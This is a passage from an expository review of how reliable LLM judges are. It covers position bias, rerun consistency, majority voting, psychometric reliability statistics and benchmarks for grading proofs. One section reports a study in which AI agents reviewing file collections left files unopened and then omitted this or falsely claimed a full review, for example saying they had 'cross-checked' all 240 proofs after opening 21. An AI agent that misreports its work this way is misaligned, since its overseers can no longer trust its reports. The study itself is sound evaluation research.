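Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench but a position bias of 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time instead of 50%. On JudgeBench, it was the most repeatable of the 17 judges but also the least accurate, with a kappa of 0.289. GLM-5 had the lowest repeat consistency on JudgeBench (84.0%), but its accuracy was 80.4%.

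A judge can be both highly repeatable and strongly position-biased without contradiction, as the imaginary judge that always picks the first answer shows. Norman and colleagues nonetheless call this combination a paradox. They predicted it before they tested the newest models, and also found it in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two judges were not useless, since Qwen 3 8B's kappa was well above zero and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 80.4% of its JudgeBench verdicts right.

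Pointwise scoring provides a more extreme case. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two local judges scored 300 answers from GPT-2, a tiny and very old model, three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people also scored the answers. Llama 3 8B had 97.3% exact consistency, but its scores on the 60 maths answers had a correlation of only 0.026 with the average human score and differed from it by 36 points. The people agreed closely with one another, so noise in the human scores does not explain the mismatch.

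The other judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, reached a correlation of 0.506 on the same GPT-2 maths answers, which suggests that they were not so uniformly poor that a judge would find few differences between them. Qwen was the less consistent judge, giving identical scores on 92.3% of all the answers. Correlations based on 60 answers are imprecise, but even a generous margin of error would leave Llama's well below Qwen's.

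A judge can also become more accurate and less consistent at the same time. *MCJudgeBench* reports that turning on reasoning raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy at temperature 0 from 82.2% to 84.8%. Over five runs at temperature 1, the share of its verdicts that changed at least once rose from 2.9% to 14.1%. This can happen, for example, when a judge that used to make the same mistake on an item every time starts to avoid it in some runs, which raises both its accuracy and its disagreement rate on that item.

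### Why reruns at temperature 0 reveal little about certainty

A judge can give the same verdict on every rerun at temperature 0 and still be almost completely uncertain. Suppose a judge has written its explanation and now assigns a probability of 51% to the verdict "A" and 49% to "B". At temperature 1, two verdicts sampled from that point would disagree about half the time. At temperature 0, the judge outputs "A" on every rerun, just as it would if the probability of "A" were 99.9%.

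Reruns at temperature 0 follow a single line of reasoning in the judge's explanation. Other lines of reasoning might usually lead to the opposite verdict, so the repeated verdict may not be the one the judge would give most often at temperature 1.

Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. They still recommend checking a judge with at least three runs at temperature 0. Those runs can detect variation caused by the servers, which matters to users who need reproducible results. To measure how close the judge came to a different verdict, a tester would have to raise the temperature or read the verdict probabilities directly, and many providers do not give access to those probabilities.

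At temperature 0, swapping the answers is more informative than rerunning the prompt, because it changes the input and can change a close decision. The SAGE scores for order inconsistency were similar at different temperatures.

### More consistent judges are usually more accurate

Consistency is much more useful for comparing judges. The SAGE team ranked 13 judges by order inconsistency and by error rate on two tests with known answers. The first test, the adversarial part of LLMBar, pairs an answer that follows the instructions with a worse one that looks more appealing. The rank correlation there was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On the second test, 599 SAGE questions with correct labels from RewardBench 2, the correlation was 0.89.

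The JudgeBench results from Norman and colleagues show nearly the same thing. Across their 17 judges, the rank correlation between order consistency and accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is also 0.89. The correlation between repeat consistency at temperature 0 and accuracy is only 0.35, but it rises to 0.62 without Qwen 3 8B.

These correlations have two explanations. A high flip rate directly limits accuracy, by the rule above. Both groups of judges also range from small, old models to the strongest of their time, so general ability probably improves both consistency and accuracy. Consistency is less useful for choosing between judges of similar strength. For example, GPT-5.4 flipped on 10.5% of JudgeBench pairs and Minimax M2.7 on 15.6%, but Minimax was more accurate, at 86.8% compared with 81.2%.

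SAGE also gives a minimum error rate without an answer key. If the six answers to a question have a true ranking, a judge's verdicts must contain at least as many errors as the minimum number of changes needed to make them consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an average of 4.1 changes per 30 verdicts in the closely matched set, so at least 14% of those verdicts were wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, and measuring it would require labels.

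### Whether a stable verdict is more likely to be right

A user who needs one verdict has a different problem from a user choosing among judges. The user may want to know whether a verdict that survives a swap is more trustworthy than one that doesn't. Conflicting verdicts average 50% accuracy for every judge, so the remaining question is how often the judge is right when both verdicts agree. If f is the order flip rate, the answer is

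accuracy on stable pairs = (average accuracy − f/2) / (1 − f).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the JudgeBench figures from Norman and colleagues.

| Judge | Order flip rate | Accuracy on all pairs | Estimated accuracy on stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 96.4% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 83.1% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.1% | 75.1% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.0% | 67.6% | 78% |
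| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.6% | 69.6% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36.7% | 64.5% | 73% |

The estimates are approximate because the accuracy figures come from one order and probably leave out ties. They suggest that a stable verdict is between one and 11 percentage points more likely to be right than an unchecked one from the same judge. How often stable verdicts are right depends on the judge. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdicts about half as often as GPT-4o-mini, yet its stable verdicts were probably right less often. Shaik and colleagues measured this accuracy directly on smaller judges and found it was lower still, at 60% to 69%.

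Evidence on identical reruns and small changes of format comes from a related task. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models read a contract and decide whether it supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. They took one statement from each of 93 contracts and asked about it 12 times, three times with each of four arrangements of the request. The table separates the statements that a model labelled the same way all 12 times from the others. The last column is calculated from the published totals and counts unusable replies as wrong.

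| Model | Statements with 12 identical labels | Correct when identical | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 | 80% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 86% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72 | 89% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 92% | 51% |

For every model, a label that never changed was much more likely to be correct than one that did. The last column rests on only nine to 21 statements per model, but the gaps are wide. Again, the most consistent model, Jev, was the least reliable when its label never changed. It gave the same wrong label all 12 times on 17 statements, compared with six statements for Claude Sonnet 5.

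These models were classifying statements, not choosing between two answers, and most of the statements do not require long reasoning. Running the same experiment on JudgeBench would show whether agreement across reruns is equally informative on hard problems.

When verdicts change, neither version is clearly better. In *MCJudgeBench*, harmless changes to the prompt or the answer often corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong.

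### What a majority vote can fix

The obvious remedy for unstable verdicts is to run the judge several times and take the majority. Whether this helps depends on how often the judge is right about each item. If it is right 60% of the time, a vote of three independent runs is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If a judge choosing between two verdicts is right 60% of the time on an item, a majority vote of three independent runs is right 64.8% of the time. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35.2% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy by 4.8 points on the first kind of item and worsens it by the same amount on the second. Two single runs disagree 48% of the time on both kinds, so a tester without an answer key cannot tell which kind an item is.

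The next table assumes a test with equal numbers of both kinds.

| Runs in each vote | Right on the 60% items | Right on the 40% items | Overall accuracy | Chance that two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 48% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 50% | 46% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 50% | 43% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

With enough runs, voting makes this judge almost perfectly consistent without making it any more accurate. A vote finds the verdict the judge gives most often, which may be the wrong one. Accuracy improves overall only if the judge leans towards the right answer on more of its unstable items than it leans towards the wrong answer.

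Zhang and colleagues tested voting on their recorded labels. Taking a majority of three changed the four models' accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of requests, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. One reason is that voting cannot correct a statement that gets the same wrong label every time. On the 93 contracts, statements with the same wrong label all 12 times accounted for 42% of Claude Sonnet 5's errors and 74% of Jev's. Voting did produce small gains for Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges on SummaC.

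A panel of different judges can correct a mistake that one judge always makes, if the others don't share it. In the SAGE study, combining the votes of three weaker judges reduced inconsistency on the easy set by 13% compared with the best of the three. Having several copies of one model debate the verdict usually increased inconsistency, by 158% on the easy set for Qwen3-4B. These figures measure only consistency, which voting can improve without changing accuracy.

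### What classical test theory adds

Psychologists faced a similar problem in deciding whether a stable test score meant anything. Classical test theory treats each observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores.

The term "true score" is misleading because it means the average someone would get over endless repetitions of the same test, not the score they deserve. If a judge gives every answer 20 points too many, those points become part of the true scores and do not lower the judge's reliability. High reliability can therefore show that random error is small without showing that the scores are correct.

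Another problem is that some reliability figures mostly reflect the test items, as Zhu (2026) reports in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten possible points, and so knew which points each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each point as present or absent, and 180 of the answers received usable verdicts. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of the points. Nearly all its errors were lenient, since it accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

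Zhu calculated three standard statistics, first from the judge's verdicts and then from the correct verdicts. KR-20 measures whether the points on a checklist tend to rank answers the same way. The other two, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, are for tests with a pass mark, which is six points out of ten in the table.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
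| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| Share of pass or fail decisions that match the correct ones | 0.900 | 1.000 |

A reader who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would think poorly of it, but a marker that never made a mistake would get the same figure. The reason is visible in a simple version of the KR-20 formula, for a checklist of K points with an average correlation r between them:

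K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r).

Whether an answer contained one point barely predicted whether it contained another (r = 0.098), so the formula gives 10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52, however well the judge works. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality. A judge with a 20% error rate could have almost the same KR-20 as one with a 10% error rate if it marked a more varied set of answers.

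Zhu considers the statistics sound and objects only to reading them as properties of the judge. Measuring the judge itself requires either correct labels or judgments made under varied conditions, such as several wordings of the prompt. Zhu did not vary the conditions and tested only one judge, but the argument depends on how the statistics work, not on which model was tested.

Classical test theory can also correct a mistaken conclusion that a judge is invalid. Random error in either of two sets of scores weakens the correlation between them:

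observed correlation = correlation of true scores × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students and three strong LLM judges rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had reasoned about freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The LLM judges agreed moderately with one another (alpha 0.41), but each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average rating (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

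The students' alpha, however, was only 0.09. Averaging their ratings raises the reliability to about 0.23, by the same formula as for KR-20 but with three raters in place of ten points. Even a perfect judge would then have a correlation of only about 0.48 with their average, the square root of 0.23. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is much closer to that ceiling than to 1. The calculation is rough because it mixes different kinds of correlation. The students also agreed within one point on 87% of ratings, and alpha was low partly because nearly all the ratings were high. The judges may still share a mistaken view of legal reasoning, but these correlations are weak evidence of it.

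### What item response theory adds

Item response theory, which large educational tests often use, models each response separately instead of working with total scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven judges. Each judge scored the same material with four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their model gives the probability of a score of k or higher as

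1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ))).

Here θ is the quality of the answer, βₖ is the quality above which a score of at least k is more likely than not, and α is how sharply the judge separates answers near that point. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β, but an answer's θ is the same for every version. The model can therefore separate the effect of a prompt's wording from differences between answers, whereas a plain disagreement rate combines the two.

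Choi and colleagues first check whether a judge is consistent and only then compare it with people. Their results for image judges show why both steps matter. Reliability on these tasks was 0.80 to 0.96, the highest in the study, but the judges' scores were almost uncorrelated with people's scores for the same images. The model estimates θ from the judge's own scores, so θ measures quality as that judge rates it. The separate check on prompt wording did indicate a problem, since every image judge exceeded the limit for acceptable variation.

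Choi and colleagues calculate a judge's reliability by dividing the variance of the answers' estimated qualities by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. They write that a judge with a low value "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge", and use 0.7 as the threshold. Zhu objects that the value also depends on which answers the judge happens to score. If the uncertainty is 0.2 and the qualities have a variance of 0.8, reliability is 0.8. If the answers are more closely matched and the variance is only 0.2, reliability falls to 0.5, although the judge is equally precise.

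## Whether stronger judges still fail on harder reasoning

By spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were getting about 96% of their verdicts on JudgeBench right, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. The claim that judges guess no longer fits the strongest models on problems of that kind.

JudgeBench questions have checkable results, however, so a judge can often solve the problem and compare answers. A proof or a student's written solution has to be judged on its reasoning, and it may deserve partial credit. Several tests of this harder kind of judging appeared in late 2025 and 2026, and judges make many more mistakes on them.

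### Real students' solutions

*RealMath-Eval* tests language-model judges on 224 handwritten answers from high-school exams held in autumn 2025, with 16 answers to each of 14 problems on topics such as sequences, derivatives and conic sections. The team converted the answers to text and corrected the transcription. Experts scored every answer with a step-by-step marking scheme. The judges received the same scheme and a reference solution, and had to analyse the student's steps before giving a score.

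A severe misjudgment is a score at least two points away from the expert's. The team chose that threshold because a gap of two points usually means the judge missed or wrongly credited a whole step of reasoning. For comparison, the team had language models of varying strength write 224 solutions in the role of a student, and experts graded those the same way.

| Judge | Exact score, real students | Severe misjudgments, real students | Exact score, synthetic | Severe misjudgments, synthetic |
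|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

Ambiguity in the marking scheme does not explain these rates. A second person regraded 50 of the student answers blind and gave the same score on 41. The mean squared difference was 0.18, so the other nine scores each differed by one point. Because the sample was small, the true rate of severe disagreement between human graders could still be as high as about 6%, even though none occurred in these 50 answers. The best judge's rate was 26%.

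The judges were not guessing either. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 74% of the answers within one point of the expert and missed by five or more points on only 1.8%. Its errors are also unlikely to come from an inability to solve the problems, since current models solve high-school maths almost perfectly and these judges were given the solution.

Most of Gemini 3 Pro's 64 severe misjudgments came from grading more leniently than the experts did. By the team's count, the judge and the expert disagreed in 26 cases about how much to deduct for an error, often because the judge gave credit for work that followed from a miscalculation. In another 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic. In the remaining 18, it misread solutions that skipped steps or had an unusual layout.

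All four judges did better on the synthetic solutions, though DeepSeek-V3.2 improved only slightly. The team attributes this to students making more varied and less predictable mistakes. To measure predictability, they had a small model, Qwen3-8B, read faulty passages and recorded the highest probability it gave to any token in the next step. The typical value was 0.11 for students and 0.33 for synthetic solutions. Rewriting the solutions in a different style did not close the gap in grading. A different mix of scores could also contribute, because a completely correct solution is easier to grade exactly than a half-correct one. Either way, a judge's results on model-written answers, the only kind in JudgeBench, may overstate how well it would grade people's work.

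### Full proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written proofs for 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Human experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. A judge sees only the problem and the proof, and sorts the proof into one of four classes: correct (7), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The classes are roughly equal in size, so a judge that guessed would be right about 25% of the time.

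OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 54.0%. Chance is 25%, so the same correction for chance as in kappa gives (0.54 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 39% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

The results also suggest that a judge's ability to solve problems does not fully determine how well it grades them. The version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO earned 65.7% of the available points when it tried these 30 problems itself, whereas o3 earned 20.5%. Yet Deep Think put only 50.2% of the proofs in the right class, although its average error was smaller than o3's (18.4% of the scale compared with 20.2%). A judge can find exactly where a proof fails and still misjudge whether the graders took off one point or six.

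Three papers from 2026 took the test further:

- Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, asked only whether a proof is fully correct. They used IMO-GradingBench and two similar collections, and gave the judges no reference solution.
- *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* reports pass-or-fail verdicts on IMO-GradingBench from judges that did have a reference solution. A pass means 6 or 7 points.
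- Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They made 48 flawed proofs, each designed to lose particular points in the marking scheme, and asked judges for a grade from 0 to 7.

| Test | Measure | Chance level | Best standard judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues, no reference | Accuracy, four classes | 25% | 54.0% (o3) |
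| Naik and colleagues, no reference | Balanced accuracy, two classes | 50% | 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| *Cost-Effective Automated Judging*, with reference | Kappa, pass or fail | 0 | 0.72 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Ospanov and colleagues, reference and marking scheme | Weighted kappa, 0 to 7 | 0 | below 0.70 |
| Ospanov and colleagues, neither | Weighted kappa, 0 to 7 | 0 | 0.53 |

The best judges score far above chance on all of these tests but clearly short of perfect. The rise from 54% to 87.7% partly reflects newer models, but choosing between two verdicts is also easier than choosing among four.

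Raw agreement overstates how well judges do on the pass-or-fail test, because most of the proofs fail. On the sample of 200 proofs, a judge that failed every one would have agreed with the humans 71.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time, about halfway from that baseline to perfect agreement. The open model gpt-oss-120b statistically tied with it, reaching 87.5% at about a hundredth of the cost. When three cheap judges graded all 1,000 proofs, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three judges passed.

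A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on its instructions. Naik and colleagues tried three prompts, and the strictest, which demands step-by-step checking, lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 by 27.3% because it made the model reject correct proofs. They also ran each prompt three times. Small open models were at most about 10 points less accurate than the best commercial ones but up to 25 points less consistent. Almost all of the accuracy gap came from accepting flawed proofs, which small models did 13.3 points more often on average. They rejected correct proofs only 1.1 points more often.

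Ospanov and colleagues measure agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a 7 against a 0 counts 49 times as much as a 7 against a 6. Two expert annotators reached 0.76. Gemini 3 Pro, with the marking scheme, reached 0.45 and gave 1.35 points too many on average. Using the most common of 16 grades left its kappa at 0.45, as one would expect if most of its errors were systematic.

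Ospanov and colleagues got a larger improvement by having the same model write a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each defence was. An algorithm chose which defence to rate next, favouring grades that had scored well or that it had rarely tried. After 16 rounds, kappa had risen to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.33 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. The models evidently had information about the right grade that they did not use in their first verdicts. The exact gains are uncertain, though, because the results cover only 48 proofs.

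The human grades used to check judges are also less certain on harder material. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, several people independently graded answers to 18 questions for overall progress on a scale from 0 to 3. Two graders gave the same score 56.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. The benchmark's usual graders know their own questions better, so their scores are probably more reliable. Still, a judge could grade such proofs well and agree only moderately with any one human. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test on proofs from advanced university courses, describes standard LLM judging as poorly correlated with experts. It uses more than one marking standard, so a proof that skips steps a specialist would find trivial can pass under one standard and fail under a stricter one.

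### Locating the first wrong step

A judge can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason or by a lucky guess. If it has to identify the first error, a guess is much less likely to be right.

Hard2Verify, a benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, has 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. GPT-5 was the best of 29 judges, all from 2025 or earlier. It scored 89.5 when judging whether a whole solution was correct, but 69.7 when it had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none. Its score on this second task rose to 75.7 when it labelled every step and the first one it labelled wrong was taken as its answer.

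The score is again a harmonic mean, here of the accuracies on faultless and on faulty solutions. To be right on a faulty solution, a judge has to pick the right step from about nine on average. A judge that called a quarter of solutions faultless and otherwise named a step at random would be right on 25% of the faultless solutions and about 8% of the faulty ones, for a score of about 12. Claude Sonnet 4's 39.3 is therefore weak but well above chance. It looks worse than guessing against Pandit and colleagues' baseline of 50, which suits a yes-or-no question rather than a choice among steps.

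Llama 3.3 70B scored only 2.5, with a balanced accuracy of 49.4%. Together, these figures imply that it passed about 98% of the faultless solutions and found the error in about 1% of the faulty ones. This judge does fit the definition of guessing, since it gave the same verdict on nearly every solution.

Other weak judges also tended to approve almost everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but showed it at only one point. The human annotators marked the step wrong, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the missing justification.

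### Splitting the work among specialised judges

If a judge misses flaws because it is not checking for them, one remedy is to have it check for a single kind. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) does this for IneqMath, a set of olympiad-level inequality problems. One judge checks the final answer and four check the steps. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five. The table compares each judge's verdicts with human labels on a development set.

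| What the judge checks | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conclusions drawn from a few convenient examples | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Gaps in the logic | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Unjustified approximations | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Errors in calculation | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The average F1 score of 0.93 is high, but it measures each judge separately. If their errors were independent, all five would be right on only about 60% of solutions (1.00 × 0.91 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.71). The combined verdict should be right more often, because a solution with two flaws still fails if the judges catch only one.

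These figures measure agreement after the split, so they don't show how much the split contributed. Naik and colleagues provide a before-and-after comparison. They took 140 flawed proofs and had another model, GPT-5 Mini, describe the error in each, using the correct proof and marking scheme as a guide. They then had Claude Code, a programming agent, write and refine prompts until gpt-oss-120b could find the errors. gpt-oss-120b found nearly all of them with twelve prompts combined, and 108 with the strictest prompt alone.

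A judge with twelve chances to reject a proof would catch most flawed ones even by guessing at random, so the team counted an error as found only if the judge's explanation matched the error's description. The small model could apparently find these mistakes but did not check for them when given a general prompt. One of the most useful prompts tells the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial. This exploits judges' common tendency to fill a gap silently and then approve the result.

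Prompts written to find errors also reject many correct proofs, so the final version balances them with a general prompt. It runs the general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On one collection, this raised the balanced accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which three repeat runs agreed from 76.8% to 92.0%. Voting alone can raise consistency, but the higher accuracy shows that the specialised prompts added information.

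### Eight verdicts on each of 774 reports

Recent judges can also be extremely stable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) studied AI agents that were asked to review large collections of files, and compared their reports with the files they had opened. In 774 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent's report admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review.

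The team ran the judge, Opus 4.8, eight times on each of these reports. A single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time, and all eight agreed on 705 reports. The judge was clearly not tossing a coin between two labels, which would have produced a match about 64% of the time. That figure is above 50% because each toss also counts towards the majority.

The 97.7% measures only the judge's agreement with itself. In one run, an agent opened 21 of 240 proofs and reported that it had "cross-checked" all 240. The recorded verdict was that the agent had failed to mention the gap, but a reader might reasonably call the report a false claim. If the judge distinguishes omissions from false claims incorrectly, it could make the same mistake eight times out of eight. Most of the split verdicts, 43 of 69, were between these same two categories.

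The task was also easier than judging a proof. A program had already worked out which files each agent had missed and gave the judge the list, much as a reference solution gives the answer to a maths problem. The judge did not read the agents' full transcripts.

The same paper describes how a judge could be consistently wrong about reasoning. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to check, the runs that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change. They suggest, without claiming to have established it, that some mistakes may survive because the model recognises a familiar argument and checks the version it expects. Such errors would not be random, nor would they come from an inability to solve the problem, since the model has to know the correct argument to substitute it.

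### Work without an answer key

Much professional work has no correct answer or marking scheme to judge it against. Suppose a research group asks a model to choose between a report it wrote itself and one by a member of staff, and the group's senior researchers consider the human report better. The model might choose its own report once by guessing, but random guessing would be a poor explanation if it did so on nearly every such pair.

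The model might favour its own style, or it might apply the same mistaken idea of good research when it writes and when it judges. In a control on maths answers, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's own answer with an equally poor one from another model. The same control could help to separate these explanations. But "better" here means better in the opinion of the senior researchers, and there may be no more objective standard for open-ended work.

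### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked without a language-model judge. An author, human or AI, can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and accepts the proof only if all of them hold. It gives the same verdict on every run, regardless of style or confidence, and does not need to be able to find the proof itself. None of the three explanations for judges' errors applies to the kernel.

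Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Lean can verify that exactly 19 integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, but if the author types 100 instead of 10, Lean will verify a fact about a different problem. People or LLM judges also still have to decide whether a result is interesting or well explained.

Most of the proofs in this section are in ordinary language, and Naik and colleagues report that automatic translation into formal language still handles their ambiguity and variety poorly. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging*, formal systems have reached medal standard at the IMO, but people and models will probably keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until formal tools cover the breadth of research mathematics.

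Translation can also hide the mistake that a grader needs to find. If a model fills a gap in a student's flawed argument while translating it into Lean, the kernel will accept the result. That proves the theorem, but the student's argument is still wrong.
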